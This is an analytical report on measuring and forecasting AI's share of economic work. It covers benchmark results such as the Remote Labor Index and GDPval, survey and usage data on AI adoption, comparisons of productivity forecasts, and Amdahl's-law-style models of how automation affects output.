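Even in METR's own data, tasks that take people longer are not always much harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time seems to be a reasonable measure of difficulty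 for longer software tasks but a poor one for much other work. This is a problem for any model that ranks all tasks by how long they take people.

### Tests of complete deliverables

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can deliver finished products. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as a set of 240 real freelance projects that represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with that of a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Every project counts equally, whatever its length or price.

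The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the test. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reproduces the 10 November ranking, in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

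Some of this rise comes from a better setup for the agents. In the July round, each agent had a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised its work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, while the median freelance price was $200. The scores of 2025 and 2026 therefore don't measure the models alone, although a firm hiring an AI agent would care about how well the model and setup work together. The Center for AI Safety said on X that the score doubles every three months, according to Welingelichte Kringen. That fits the past year, but a score of 41% can double only once more because the maximum is 100%.

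Measured success rates also depend on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the underlying 3D model was malformed. Only a judge who opened the 3D file would notice. The MIT workers saw only text and could not have made this kind of check, which is a reason to treat the high success rates based on their judgments with some caution.

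In the July results, success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. For example, AI still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but it finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. These results support the MIT finding of a flat curve, with much longer tasks and stricter judges. But they weaken the idea that a flat curve means gradual change, since AI can improve very quickly on long and short tasks together. The best score rose by 39 points in little more than a year, about four times as fast as success rates in the MIT study.

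OpenAI's GDPval tests AI systems on smaller products, such as reports, slides and spreadsheets. Its full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries, which OpenAI developed with professionals who had 14 years of experience on average. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* describes how experienced professionals compare the AI's report with another professional's and choose the better one. CoinGeek reported that when OpenAI released the test in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 47% of tasks and GPT-5 in 38.8%. GPT-5.2 later reached parity with the professionals.

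More recent GDPval scores are hard to compare with these. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, an independent version of the test, compares answers in pairs and gives each model a chess-style rating. Claude Opus 4.8 led the leaderboard in June 2026 with 1,890. The ratings rank the models against each other but don't measure how often any of them beats a person.

### How the same models can score 2.5% and 70%

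UNU's *Beyond the Hype* reports that GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, yet the same model won or tied in 38.8% of GDPval tasks. In the MIT study, the best models of the same period succeeded at around 70% of typical tasks. The MIT figure is higher partly because the study set a lower standard than GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which both require work as good as a professional's. Since those two tests have nearly the same standard, most of the gap between their scores must come from differences in their tasks.

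Language models are best at writing text from information they are given, which is all that the MIT assignments required. GDPval tasks also require formatted documents and spreadsheets. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index need a 3D model, an animation or an architectural drawing, and agents are still weak at using the professional software for making these.

Large projects also give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose a project has 35 parts that must all be right, and the agent gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It completes 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, of such projects. On a report with five parts, the same agent succeeds 59% of the time. If it improves from 90% to 97.5% on each part, its success rate on the large projects rises to 41%.

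These numbers are invented to match the real scores, and real mistakes are not independent. The number of parts in a project is also not the same as the number of hours it takes, because success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall with length. But the example shows how a modest improvement in reliability can turn near-total failure into frequent success. It also fits a report in Welingelichte Kringen that the projects still hardest for AI have many files that must agree with one another, such as the drawings and 3D model of a house.

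Even the hardest of these tests is easier than a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Somebody has already decided what to make, collected the files and written the brief. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out conversations with the client and projects that run for months, so a score of 41% does not mean AI can do 41% of remote work.

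## How much of the economy's work does AI do today?

Researchers estimate how much work people give AI from surveys of firms and workers and from AI companies' usage records, because tests only show what AI can do. Most of this evidence describes the United States, where about a quarter of firms now use AI, but AI probably accounts for only a few percent of work, weighted by hours.

### Firms that use AI

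Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reprints the results.

The newest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November, is 25.0%, but the wording of the question had changed by then. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) explains that an executive order made the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The first result with the new wording was 24.2%, so the change seems to have made little difference.

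An earlier change in the question's wording had a much larger effect. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which leaves out a lot of office work. About 12% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes to that question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the broader one by February 2026. Most of that increase came from the new wording, so a chart that joined the two series would greatly overstate the growth in AI use.

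A firm can truthfully tell a survey that it uses AI if one employee drafted one email with ChatGPT. The headline share of firms using AI also gives a three-person bakery the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. By October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine.

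Some other counts are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company, whose customers may not be typical. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme, and 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 18% of those using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for such a programme are also probably keener on new tools than most.

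Large companies show a similar gap between using AI and profiting from it. The consulting firm McKinsey found in August 2026 that more of them were scaling up AI agents than a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profits had stayed flat. One likely reason is that buying access to AI isn't enough to produce the gains. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, people said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI.

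### Hours that workers spend with AI

Workers report more AI use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys of firms and workers and reports that, at the end of 2025, about 18% of firms used AI, while about 41% of workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for their jobs. Part of the gap exists because large firms, which employ more people, are more likely to use AI. Some workers probably also use AI without the knowledge of the person who fills in their firm's Census form.

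The worker figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. The survey also measures how long people use AI, which is a much closer measure of AI's share of work. TechInformed reports that St. Louis Fed economists estimate that 43% of workers used AI on the job in January and February 2026, and that 5.2% of all US work hours were spent using it. If users work average hours, they use AI for about 12% of their work time, or roughly five hours of a 40-hour week.

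Hours spent using AI are still hours of human work, so the survey measures the work AI saves by asking users how much longer the same work would have taken without it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), Bick, Blandin and Deming report that users estimated a saving of 5.4% of their hours, and translate this into a productivity gain of 1.1% for the whole workforce. By the second quarter of 2026, according to the commentator Dror Poleg, nearly four in ten employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, up from about three in ten in late 2024. Poleg describes the hours spent with AI and the hours saved as rising slowly.

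AI use is also spread thinly over many kinds of work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of their tasks they use AI for. In 80% of occupations, and for 40% of job tasks, at least one worker in five uses it. In most of those cases, fewer than half do. Some people use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work, and exposure scores explain only about half the variation in use across workers.

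### What people ask Claude to do

Surveys depend on people's memory, but AI companies have records of what their customers asked for. Anthropic publishes detailed summaries of these records in its Economic Index. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Claude then matched each one to a task on O\*NET's list.

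Claude also sorts conversations by how the person and the AI divide the work. Two patterns count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives Claude a task, such as translating a paragraph, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", Claude does the work and the user only sends corrections. Three other patterns count as augmentation. In these, the user works on something with Claude over several rounds, asks for explanations, or asks Claude to check the user's own work.

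These labels describe the form of the conversation, so someone who asks for a report in one message and then spends the afternoon rewriting it counts as having automated the task.

In January 2025, 56% of Claude.ai conversations were augmentation and 41% were automation. Automation was briefly more common that August, but by November augmentation was at 52% and automation at 45%. PPC Land puts augmentation at 53% in February 2026. These figures aren't limited to work, which accounted for only 46% of the November conversations. The rest were for personal use or coursework.

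Business use through the API looks different, with about three-quarters of the November records counted as automation. This is partly because each API record holds only one request and one reply, so any later correction goes unseen. In February, Anthropic (2026) found that automation had "decreased sharply" in the API data. By then Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made up a large share of the traffic, and it breaks a programming job into many small requests. The drop may therefore reflect the mix of products more than businesses deciding to delegate less.

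In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat and office tools, while a typical Claude Code session producing one contained a single human prompt. The requests were similar, so a shift of users from the chat and office tools to Claude Code would raise the measured rate of automation even if the models stayed the same.

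### Effective AI coverage

In about 49% of occupations, at least a quarter of the tasks had appeared in Claude's records by early 2026. This count doesn't account for how long each task takes, and it includes tasks at which Claude often fails.

Anthropic's "effective AI coverage" corrects for both problems. It estimates the fraction of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully:

effective coverage = Σ (share of working time spent on task i × Claude's success rate on task i)

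Tasks that don't appear in the records add nothing to effective coverage. Suppose a clerk has nine tasks, and Claude's records contain two of them. One takes up 70% of the clerk's day, and Claude succeeds at it 80% of the time. The other takes up 10% of the day, and Claude succeeds at it 60% of the time. Task coverage is two out of nine, or 22%. Effective coverage is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 62%.

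Those success rates and time shares are invented, but data entry workers follow the same pattern. Only two of their nine tasks appear in Claude's records, but one of them, reading documents and entering the data, takes up most of their time. Radiologists also rank higher on effective coverage than on task coverage, because they spend most of their day interpreting images and writing reports. Microbiologists rank lower, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory research that takes most of their time.

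Several inputs to this measure are uncertain. Claude estimates the task lengths, and it judges success from the transcript alone, which doesn't show errors discovered later, such as a mistake in a spreadsheet. If users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rates also overstate how well it would do on the rest of the job.

Effective coverage is also closer to a success rate than to a measure of adoption. A high score for radiologists doesn't show that any hospital has handed their tasks over to Claude. Anthropic similarly notes that a conversation matching the task of giving a lecture may not reduce the time teachers spend lecturing.

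### From conversations to working hours

Suppose an employee has ten work conversations with Claude in a 40-hour week. By Claude's estimates, the average Claude.ai conversation takes about 15 minutes of the user's time, and the same task would take a person 3.1 hours without AI. The employee therefore spends 2.5 hours with Claude, or 6% of the week. Without Claude, the ten tasks would have taken 31 hours. Together with the other 37.5 hours of work, the week's output would have taken 68.5 hours, and the tasks done with Claude account for 45% of that. If the employee has nine colleagues who never use AI, Claude's share for the whole office is 0.6% when measured by time spent and 7% when measured by the time the work would have taken without AI.

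To convert a share of conversations into a share of work, researchers would need to know how long each task takes with and without AI, how much work people do in total, including work away from a computer, and what the users of every other AI product are doing. They would also need to know which results people used, because even a good legal draft replaces no work if nobody sends it.

The conversation is also becoming a poor unit for measuring AI's work, because one Claude Code session can now run for hours and a single programming job can produce many API records. Agents' running time is no easier to interpret. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) count six hours of work by interactive agents for every hour worked by Anthropic's employees in August, but an agent-hour has no fixed value in human hours.

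Claude's users are also an unrepresentative sample of workers. About 30% of the 9,700 who answered the survey in the June report had computer or mathematical jobs, against 4% of US employees. Some patterns do appear in other companies' data. Anthropic says Microsoft has also found a larger share of schoolwork in poorer countries and of leisure use in richer ones. But agreement about schoolwork is only weak evidence for claims about professional work such as accountancy. Bick and colleagues add that measures based on chat records tend to put too many chats into generic activities that span many occupations. For example, a nurse and a lawyer who each ask for help with an email might look alike in the records, even though the emails belong to very different tasks.

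All these records come from Anthropic, which sells AI and uses its own model to grade that model's work. Not all the published results are flattering, though. Claude judged that it had succeeded in only 49% of the API records. Anthropic has also run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of its usage data. Still, relying on the company's estimates of time saved would be unwise when workers' own reports are so different. Claude's averages imply that people finish tasks about 12 times as fast with its help. The survey figures imply that users spend 12% of their hours with AI and save another 5.4%, which makes them only about one and a half times as fast while using it.

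Some of this difference probably comes from checking and editing outside the chat, and some may come from tasks that nobody would have spent three hours on, like the literature reviews in Cunningham's example.

The worker surveys therefore give the best available estimate of AI's share of work hours. In early 2026, people in the US used AI during about 5.2 of every 100 hours they worked. If four in ten workers use AI and each saves 5.4% of their hours, AI saved about 2.2 hours for every 100 worked, and the same output would have taken about 102 hours without it. AI's share is then about 2% if we count only the time it saved, and about 7% if we also count the hours during which people used it.

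Both numbers are rough. The rate of time saved dates from early 2025, and the FRED Blog reports that savings have grown since. Users guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and they may count work they would otherwise never have done. The worldwide share is probably lower than the American one, since people in poorer countries use Claude much less.

The estimate's largest omission is work AI does without an employee, such as answering a customer's billing question through the API. A survey of workers can't measure this because nobody spends working hours on it. If such systems did work that would otherwise take 2–3% of people's working hours, the lower estimate of 2% would roughly double.

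## What share of economic work is AI projected to do, and why do projections differ?

AI does a few percent of American work today. Some economists expect its share to reach about 5% by the mid-2030s, while others have published scenarios in which it reaches 30% by 2030. Most estimate the share only as a step towards forecasting productivity or gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, and those forecasts differ even more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 of them from March 2023 to September 2025. The amount AI adds to yearly growth ranges from 0.07 percentage points to 30, which is GATE's forecast. Many of the lower forecasts multiply the same few numbers together, so it is fairly easy to see which number makes them differ.

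### Acemoglu's estimate

The lowest forecast comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Cunningham gives the inputs from the 2024 draft. Acemoglu took 20% of US tasks, weighted by their share of GDP, as exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years:

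20% × 23% = 4.6% of tasks

On each of these tasks, AI saves 27% of the labour cost. Tasks also need equipment and buildings, and Acemoglu's result implies that labour makes up about 57% of their total cost:

4.6% × 27% × 57% = 0.71%

This is the total productivity gain over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because early trials of AI covered tasks that are easy to learn. After allowing for harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context, he estimated that the gain would be below 0.53%.

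The multiplication relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose contract review makes up 2% of all costs in an economy, and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. Under Hulten's theorem, the sum of these savings is the productivity gain for the whole economy, however the tasks depend on one another. In a competitive market, firms have already adjusted their spending so that an extra dollar adds equally to output wherever they spend it. Their spending on a task therefore shows how much a small improvement in it is worth.

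The theorem is exact only for small changes, because spending shifts between tasks as some become much cheaper. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error for a case in which AI does 12% of all work. The theorem gives a productivity gain of 3.2%, and the full calculation gives 2.9%. An error of that size can't explain why forecasts differ by a factor of ten or more.

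The weakest of Acemoglu's inputs is the 23%, which comes from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, software that interprets images. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which covers more than 420 O\*NET tasks, shows how researchers estimate the cost of this kind of automation. It used ChatGPT to estimate how many separate visual judgements each task needs, how many categories each judgement has to distinguish, and how much of the worker's time depends on vision. For example, one task might need 20 yes-or-no checks, while a zoologist identifying animals makes a single judgement among 500 species. These features determine the cost of developing a suitable system, which a firm then has to compare with the wages it would save.

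Language models have very different costs. A developer trains one model and thousands of firms use it for many kinds of work, so none of them has to recover the cost of building it alone. Firms still have to fit the model into their work and check its results, but there is no good reason to expect the same 23% to apply. Borrowing that figure cuts Acemoglu's estimate by more than three quarters.

### Penn Wharton and Goldman Sachs

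The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, follows Acemoglu's method and gets a larger result. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (September 2025), estimates that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. He keeps Acemoglu's 23% but uses an exposed share of 40%, which is twice Acemoglu's.

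Both exposure figures come from the same ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do, and scored the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The middle category, scored 0.5, covers tasks that AI could do 50–90% of. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took that score to mean that AI could do exactly half of each task, and left the category out because he counted only tasks that AI could do more than half of. Arnon includes the category and counts each of its tasks as 70% exposed. He also gives more weight to the next category up. Arnon's reading is closer to the original definitions, so Acemoglu's 20% looks like an underestimate even of what the raters thought possible in 2023.

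Goldman Sachs made a much higher forecast in March 2023. According to Cunningham's summary, the bank's economists reviewed work activities in more than 900 occupations and assumed that AI could do those up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale. They concluded that AI could substitute for up to a quarter of current work, and that labour productivity might rise by 15% over about ten years. Labour productivity, or output per worker, rises by more than total factor productivity because firms also add machines and software. Dividing the 15% by 1.5, a conversion factor that Cunningham reports from another study, gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 10%.

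The table applies Acemoglu's formula to all three sets of inputs. The Arnon column uses his starting values and Acemoglu's 57% for labour's share of costs. Goldman's economists didn't use this formula, so the 40% saving is the value that would reproduce their result.

| | Acemoglu | Arnon | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Part of that which firms automate | 23% | 23% | 100% |
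| Share of work affected | 4.6% | 9.2% | 25% |
| Saving on the total cost of that work | 15% | 14% | 40% |
| Productivity gain | 0.7% | 1.3% | 10% |

Almost all of the difference between Acemoglu's and Arnon's estimates is in the first row. Arnon's published figures are higher than 1.3% because he expects the share of GDP affected to grow to about 15% over two decades and the labour saving to rise from 25% to 40%. Goldman's exposed share is close to Acemoglu's, but Goldman applies no equivalent of the 23%, and its implied saving per task is more than twice as large.

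Arnon bases his 25% saving on trials of augmentation, in which people mostly worked with AI's help. For example, customer-service agents completed 14% more tasks and programmers worked 56% faster. When AI does a task by itself, the firm saves the person's whole wage for that task, minus the cost of running the AI and checking the result. A forecast that applies savings from augmentation to automated tasks will therefore be too low if the checking is quick.

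Goldman's ten-year forecast also has a different starting date from Acemoglu's, because it begins after widespread business adoption, which in earlier technological revolutions came about 20 years after the breakthrough. It is therefore not a forecast for 2033, although people often quote the two together as if they covered the same decade.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues, who published their scenarios through the Anthropic Institute, attach no probabilities to them. Each scenario specifies how much of the economy's work AI can affect by the start of 2030, how much of that work people use it for, and how much it saves. The shares in the table weight tasks by the wages people earned for them in 2024.

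| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of all work that AI automates | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| Cost saving where people use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

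In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of the work and raises total factor productivity by 0.7% by 2030. These figures are close to Acemoglu's, but his are for the mid-2030s. Korinek and colleagues group Arnon's Penn Wharton forecast with the substantial scenario, although its figure of 1.5% by 2035 is much closer to the modest one.

The extreme scenario combines three higher assumptions that together make its productivity gain about 20 times as large as the modest scenario's. AI can affect 2.5 times as much work, people use it for three times as large a share of that work, and the gain on each task is 2.7 times as large (on the logarithmic scale the model uses). Because these factors multiply, someone who is somewhat more optimistic about capability, adoption and savings can project a very different economy.

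GDP rises by much more than productivity in these scenarios, because automation moves work from people to capital and the economy builds more capital to do it. In the extreme scenario, total factor productivity is 13% higher than without AI, the capital stock is 56% higher, and GDP is 32% higher. The GDP gain depends on how readily investors supply that capital. It falls to 21% if supply responds only a third as strongly as Korinek and colleagues assume, and rises to 43% if capital is available without limit at an unchanged return.

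All three scenarios start from AI doing 1.4% of work in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues get this figure by estimating that AI can affect 14% of work, based on which tasks people already use Claude for, and that people use it for a tenth of that. To reach the 2030 values, AI's share of work has to double about every 28 months in the modest scenario, every 14 in the substantial one and every nine or ten in the extreme one. The share of US firms that use AI has recently grown fast enough to double in just under two years. That pace is between the modest and substantial scenarios, but it doesn't account for increased use within firms that already use AI.

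The starting value is probably too low. Korinek and colleagues call their 14% conservative, and the worker surveys in the previous section imply that people already use AI for about 7% of US work, measured by the time the work would have taken without it. That is higher than the modest scenario's figure for 2030, so the scenario already looks out of date, although the surveys may count hours in which AI contributed very little.

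The model could also be wrong in the other direction. It leaves out most of the feedback from AI research to AI progress, as well as advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also assumes that someone will buy everything the economy can produce. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) points out that people who lose their jobs normally spend less, which would reduce demand and further damage the economy.

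Nolan also reports on an essay in which the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss predictions of double-digit growth over the next decade. To become ten times richer in 15 years, an economy would have to grow by 16.6% a year, and at that pace it would be 100 times richer after 30. Moll thinks such growth would need several things to go right at once, including AI that improves itself and faster adoption than for any earlier technology. This is a good argument against decades of explosive growth but a weaker one against the extreme scenario, which reaches 15% growth only in its final year and includes no claim that this rate will last.

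### What experts and the public expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is based on people's forecasts instead of a model. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title, lists the participants as 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

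The participants considered three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, the economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%.

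Yet the median forecast in every group was GDP growth of only 2.5% a year, half a point above the usual medium-run forecasts. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the work, has no new physical abilities, and the economy grows more than four times as fast.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected it to arrive at different times. This makes the two views very hard to reconcile by arguing about benchmarks. Those who expected little change cited slow adoption, regulation, infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies. The economists may well be right about the delays, but growth of 3.5% seems low for a world in which machines can do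 most jobs at the same cost as people. The economists' own forecasts for the rapid scenario also varied much more than their overall forecasts.

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and put their answers into the Anthropic model. The median answers were that AI would be able to affect 44% of the economy's work by 2030 and that people would use it for 40% of that, or about 18% of all work. The median respondent's answers implied GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The survey is better evidence of how much people disagree than of what will happen. The researchers had to convert answers about eight example tasks, from business emails to a Nobel-level discovery, into a share of all knowledge work, and about 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

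Questions about full automation are even more sensitive to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many of the researchers had no settled view. The forecasts had also moved a lot in a year, from 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

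### Capability, adoption and cost

Forecasters disagree partly about which tasks to count, as the two readings of the same exposure ratings show. They disagree more deeply about whether to assume that AI will become able to do more tasks. In Arnon's projection, AI gets cheaper and more useful, but the exposed share of the economy rises only because sectors such as software grow faster than others. The projection assumes that AI in 2055 still can't do any task that raters in 2023 considered out of reach. This simplification is reasonable for a short forecast but poor for one that runs to 2075, given how fast scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen.

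Faster improvement doesn't guarantee faster adoption. Arnon bases his timeline on personal computers, the internet and cloud computing, which 40–50% of workers used by the end of each technology's first decade. The extreme Anthropic scenario requires people to use AI for 60% of the work it can affect by 2030, about seven years after ChatGPT came out. Nolan reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume. If he is right, AI could become as capable as the extreme scenario projects, on schedule, without producing the growth it projects.

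Cost could also hold automation back, and it depends on success rates as much as on prices. Claude Fable 5 had a success rate of 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index in July. At that rate, a firm that spent the full $150 budget on every project would have paid about $950 for each acceptable result, compared with a median freelance price of $200. At November's record rate of 41% and the same budget, the cost would fall to about $366, excluding the cost of checking which results were acceptable. But AI is already far cheaper than a person for a routine email, which costs almost nothing to generate and takes seconds to check.

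Prices are falling as well. Nolan reports that, by Ramp's figures, the cost of a million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) fell from about $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in Ramp's latest index. Some of this drop is probably due to firms choosing cheaper models. Still, any fixed estimate of the share of tasks worth automating, such as Acemoglu's 23%, will soon be out of date.

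### How the early forecasts have fared

Acemoglu's forecast runs to the mid-2030s, but the evidence so far suggests that it was too low. His inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2% of all labour costs after ten years (a 27% saving on 4.6% of tasks). American workers' reports imply that it already saves about 2% of working hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming converted an early version of those reports into a productivity gain of 1.1%, which is also above Acemoglu's ten-year forecast for productivity.

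But an hour saved adds nothing to output if the worker spends it on something useless. Karger and colleagues conclude that any effect of AI on national economic statistics is still hard to separate from normal fluctuations, and most large companies report no effect on profits. So Acemoglu may have underestimated how much people would use AI but been roughly right about how little it would add to output by now.

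AI use reached 43% of US workers in just over three years, rather than the decade or so that Arnon's comparison with earlier technologies would suggest. But a timeline based on the number of users will overstate how much work has changed, because these workers use AI for only about an eighth of their working time.

Goldman's forecast is the hardest to judge because it depends on when adoption becomes widespread. The bank linked past productivity booms to the point when about half of businesses had adopted a technology. Nolan reports that, by Ramp's count, 56.1% of US businesses were paying for AI in August 2026, so the forecast's ten-year period may already have begun. The Census Bureau, however, counts only a quarter of firms as using AI.

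## Why can AI do most tasks and still add little to output?

However fast AI becomes, it adds little to output if it speeds up work that wasn't limiting output. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who argued in 1967 against relying on machines that split a program among many processors. As processors are added, the parts of the program that can't be split soon take up most of the running time.

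The same thing happens to a consultant who needs ten hours for a report, nine for research and drafting and one for meeting the client. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times faster, those nine hours shrink to 54 minutes. The report now takes 1 hour 54 minutes, so she can finish 5.3 times as many. If the AI were infinitely fast, she would still need the hour with the client, and could never finish more than ten times as many. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction f of the working hours by a factor s,

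total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of hours that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* uses a formula of the same form to argue that large productivity gains require AI both to take on more of the work and to get much faster or cheaper at it. The table shows that when AI covers half the hours, going from ten times as fast to infinitely fast barely helps. Covering 99% of the hours instead of 90% also barely helps if AI is only twice as fast.

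### From one worker to an economy

Amdahl's law assumes that every report needs the same mix of steps and that the consultant spends the time she saves on more reports. An economy is more flexible, because people can buy more of whatever has become cheap. But workers whose tasks disappear may not move to the tasks that remain. Two formulas based on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, cover these possibilities when σ is below 1.

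The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, each with an output of 1. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, or 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals, so it starts at 1.

Now suppose AI can do 50 of the tasks in unlimited amounts. One divided by an unlimited output is zero, so the average falls to 0.5 and total output doubles. This assumes that the people who used to do those tasks sit idle. If they move to the other 50 tasks and do them as well as the people already there, each of those tasks has twice the workers and twice the output. The average then falls to half of 0.5, or 0.25, and total output is four times its original level.

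For other values of σ below 1, total output Y depends on the tasks' outputs y in nearly the same way:

Y = (average of y^(−p))^(−1/p), where p = (1 − σ)/σ

When a fraction f of tasks becomes unlimited, those tasks again drop out of the average. If the freed workers stay idle, the remaining tasks still have an output of 1, so the average is 1 − f and

Y = (1 − f)^(−1/p) = (1 − f)^(−σ/(1−σ))

If the workers move, each remaining task has an output of 1/(1 − f). The average is then (1 − f) × (1 − f)^p, which gives

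Y = (1 − f)^(−(1+p)/p) = (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

Moving the workers therefore multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − f), the limit in Amdahl's law. When σ is zero, this is the entire gain, so output does not rise if the workers stay idle.

The table shows total output as a multiple of its starting value.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move |
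|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

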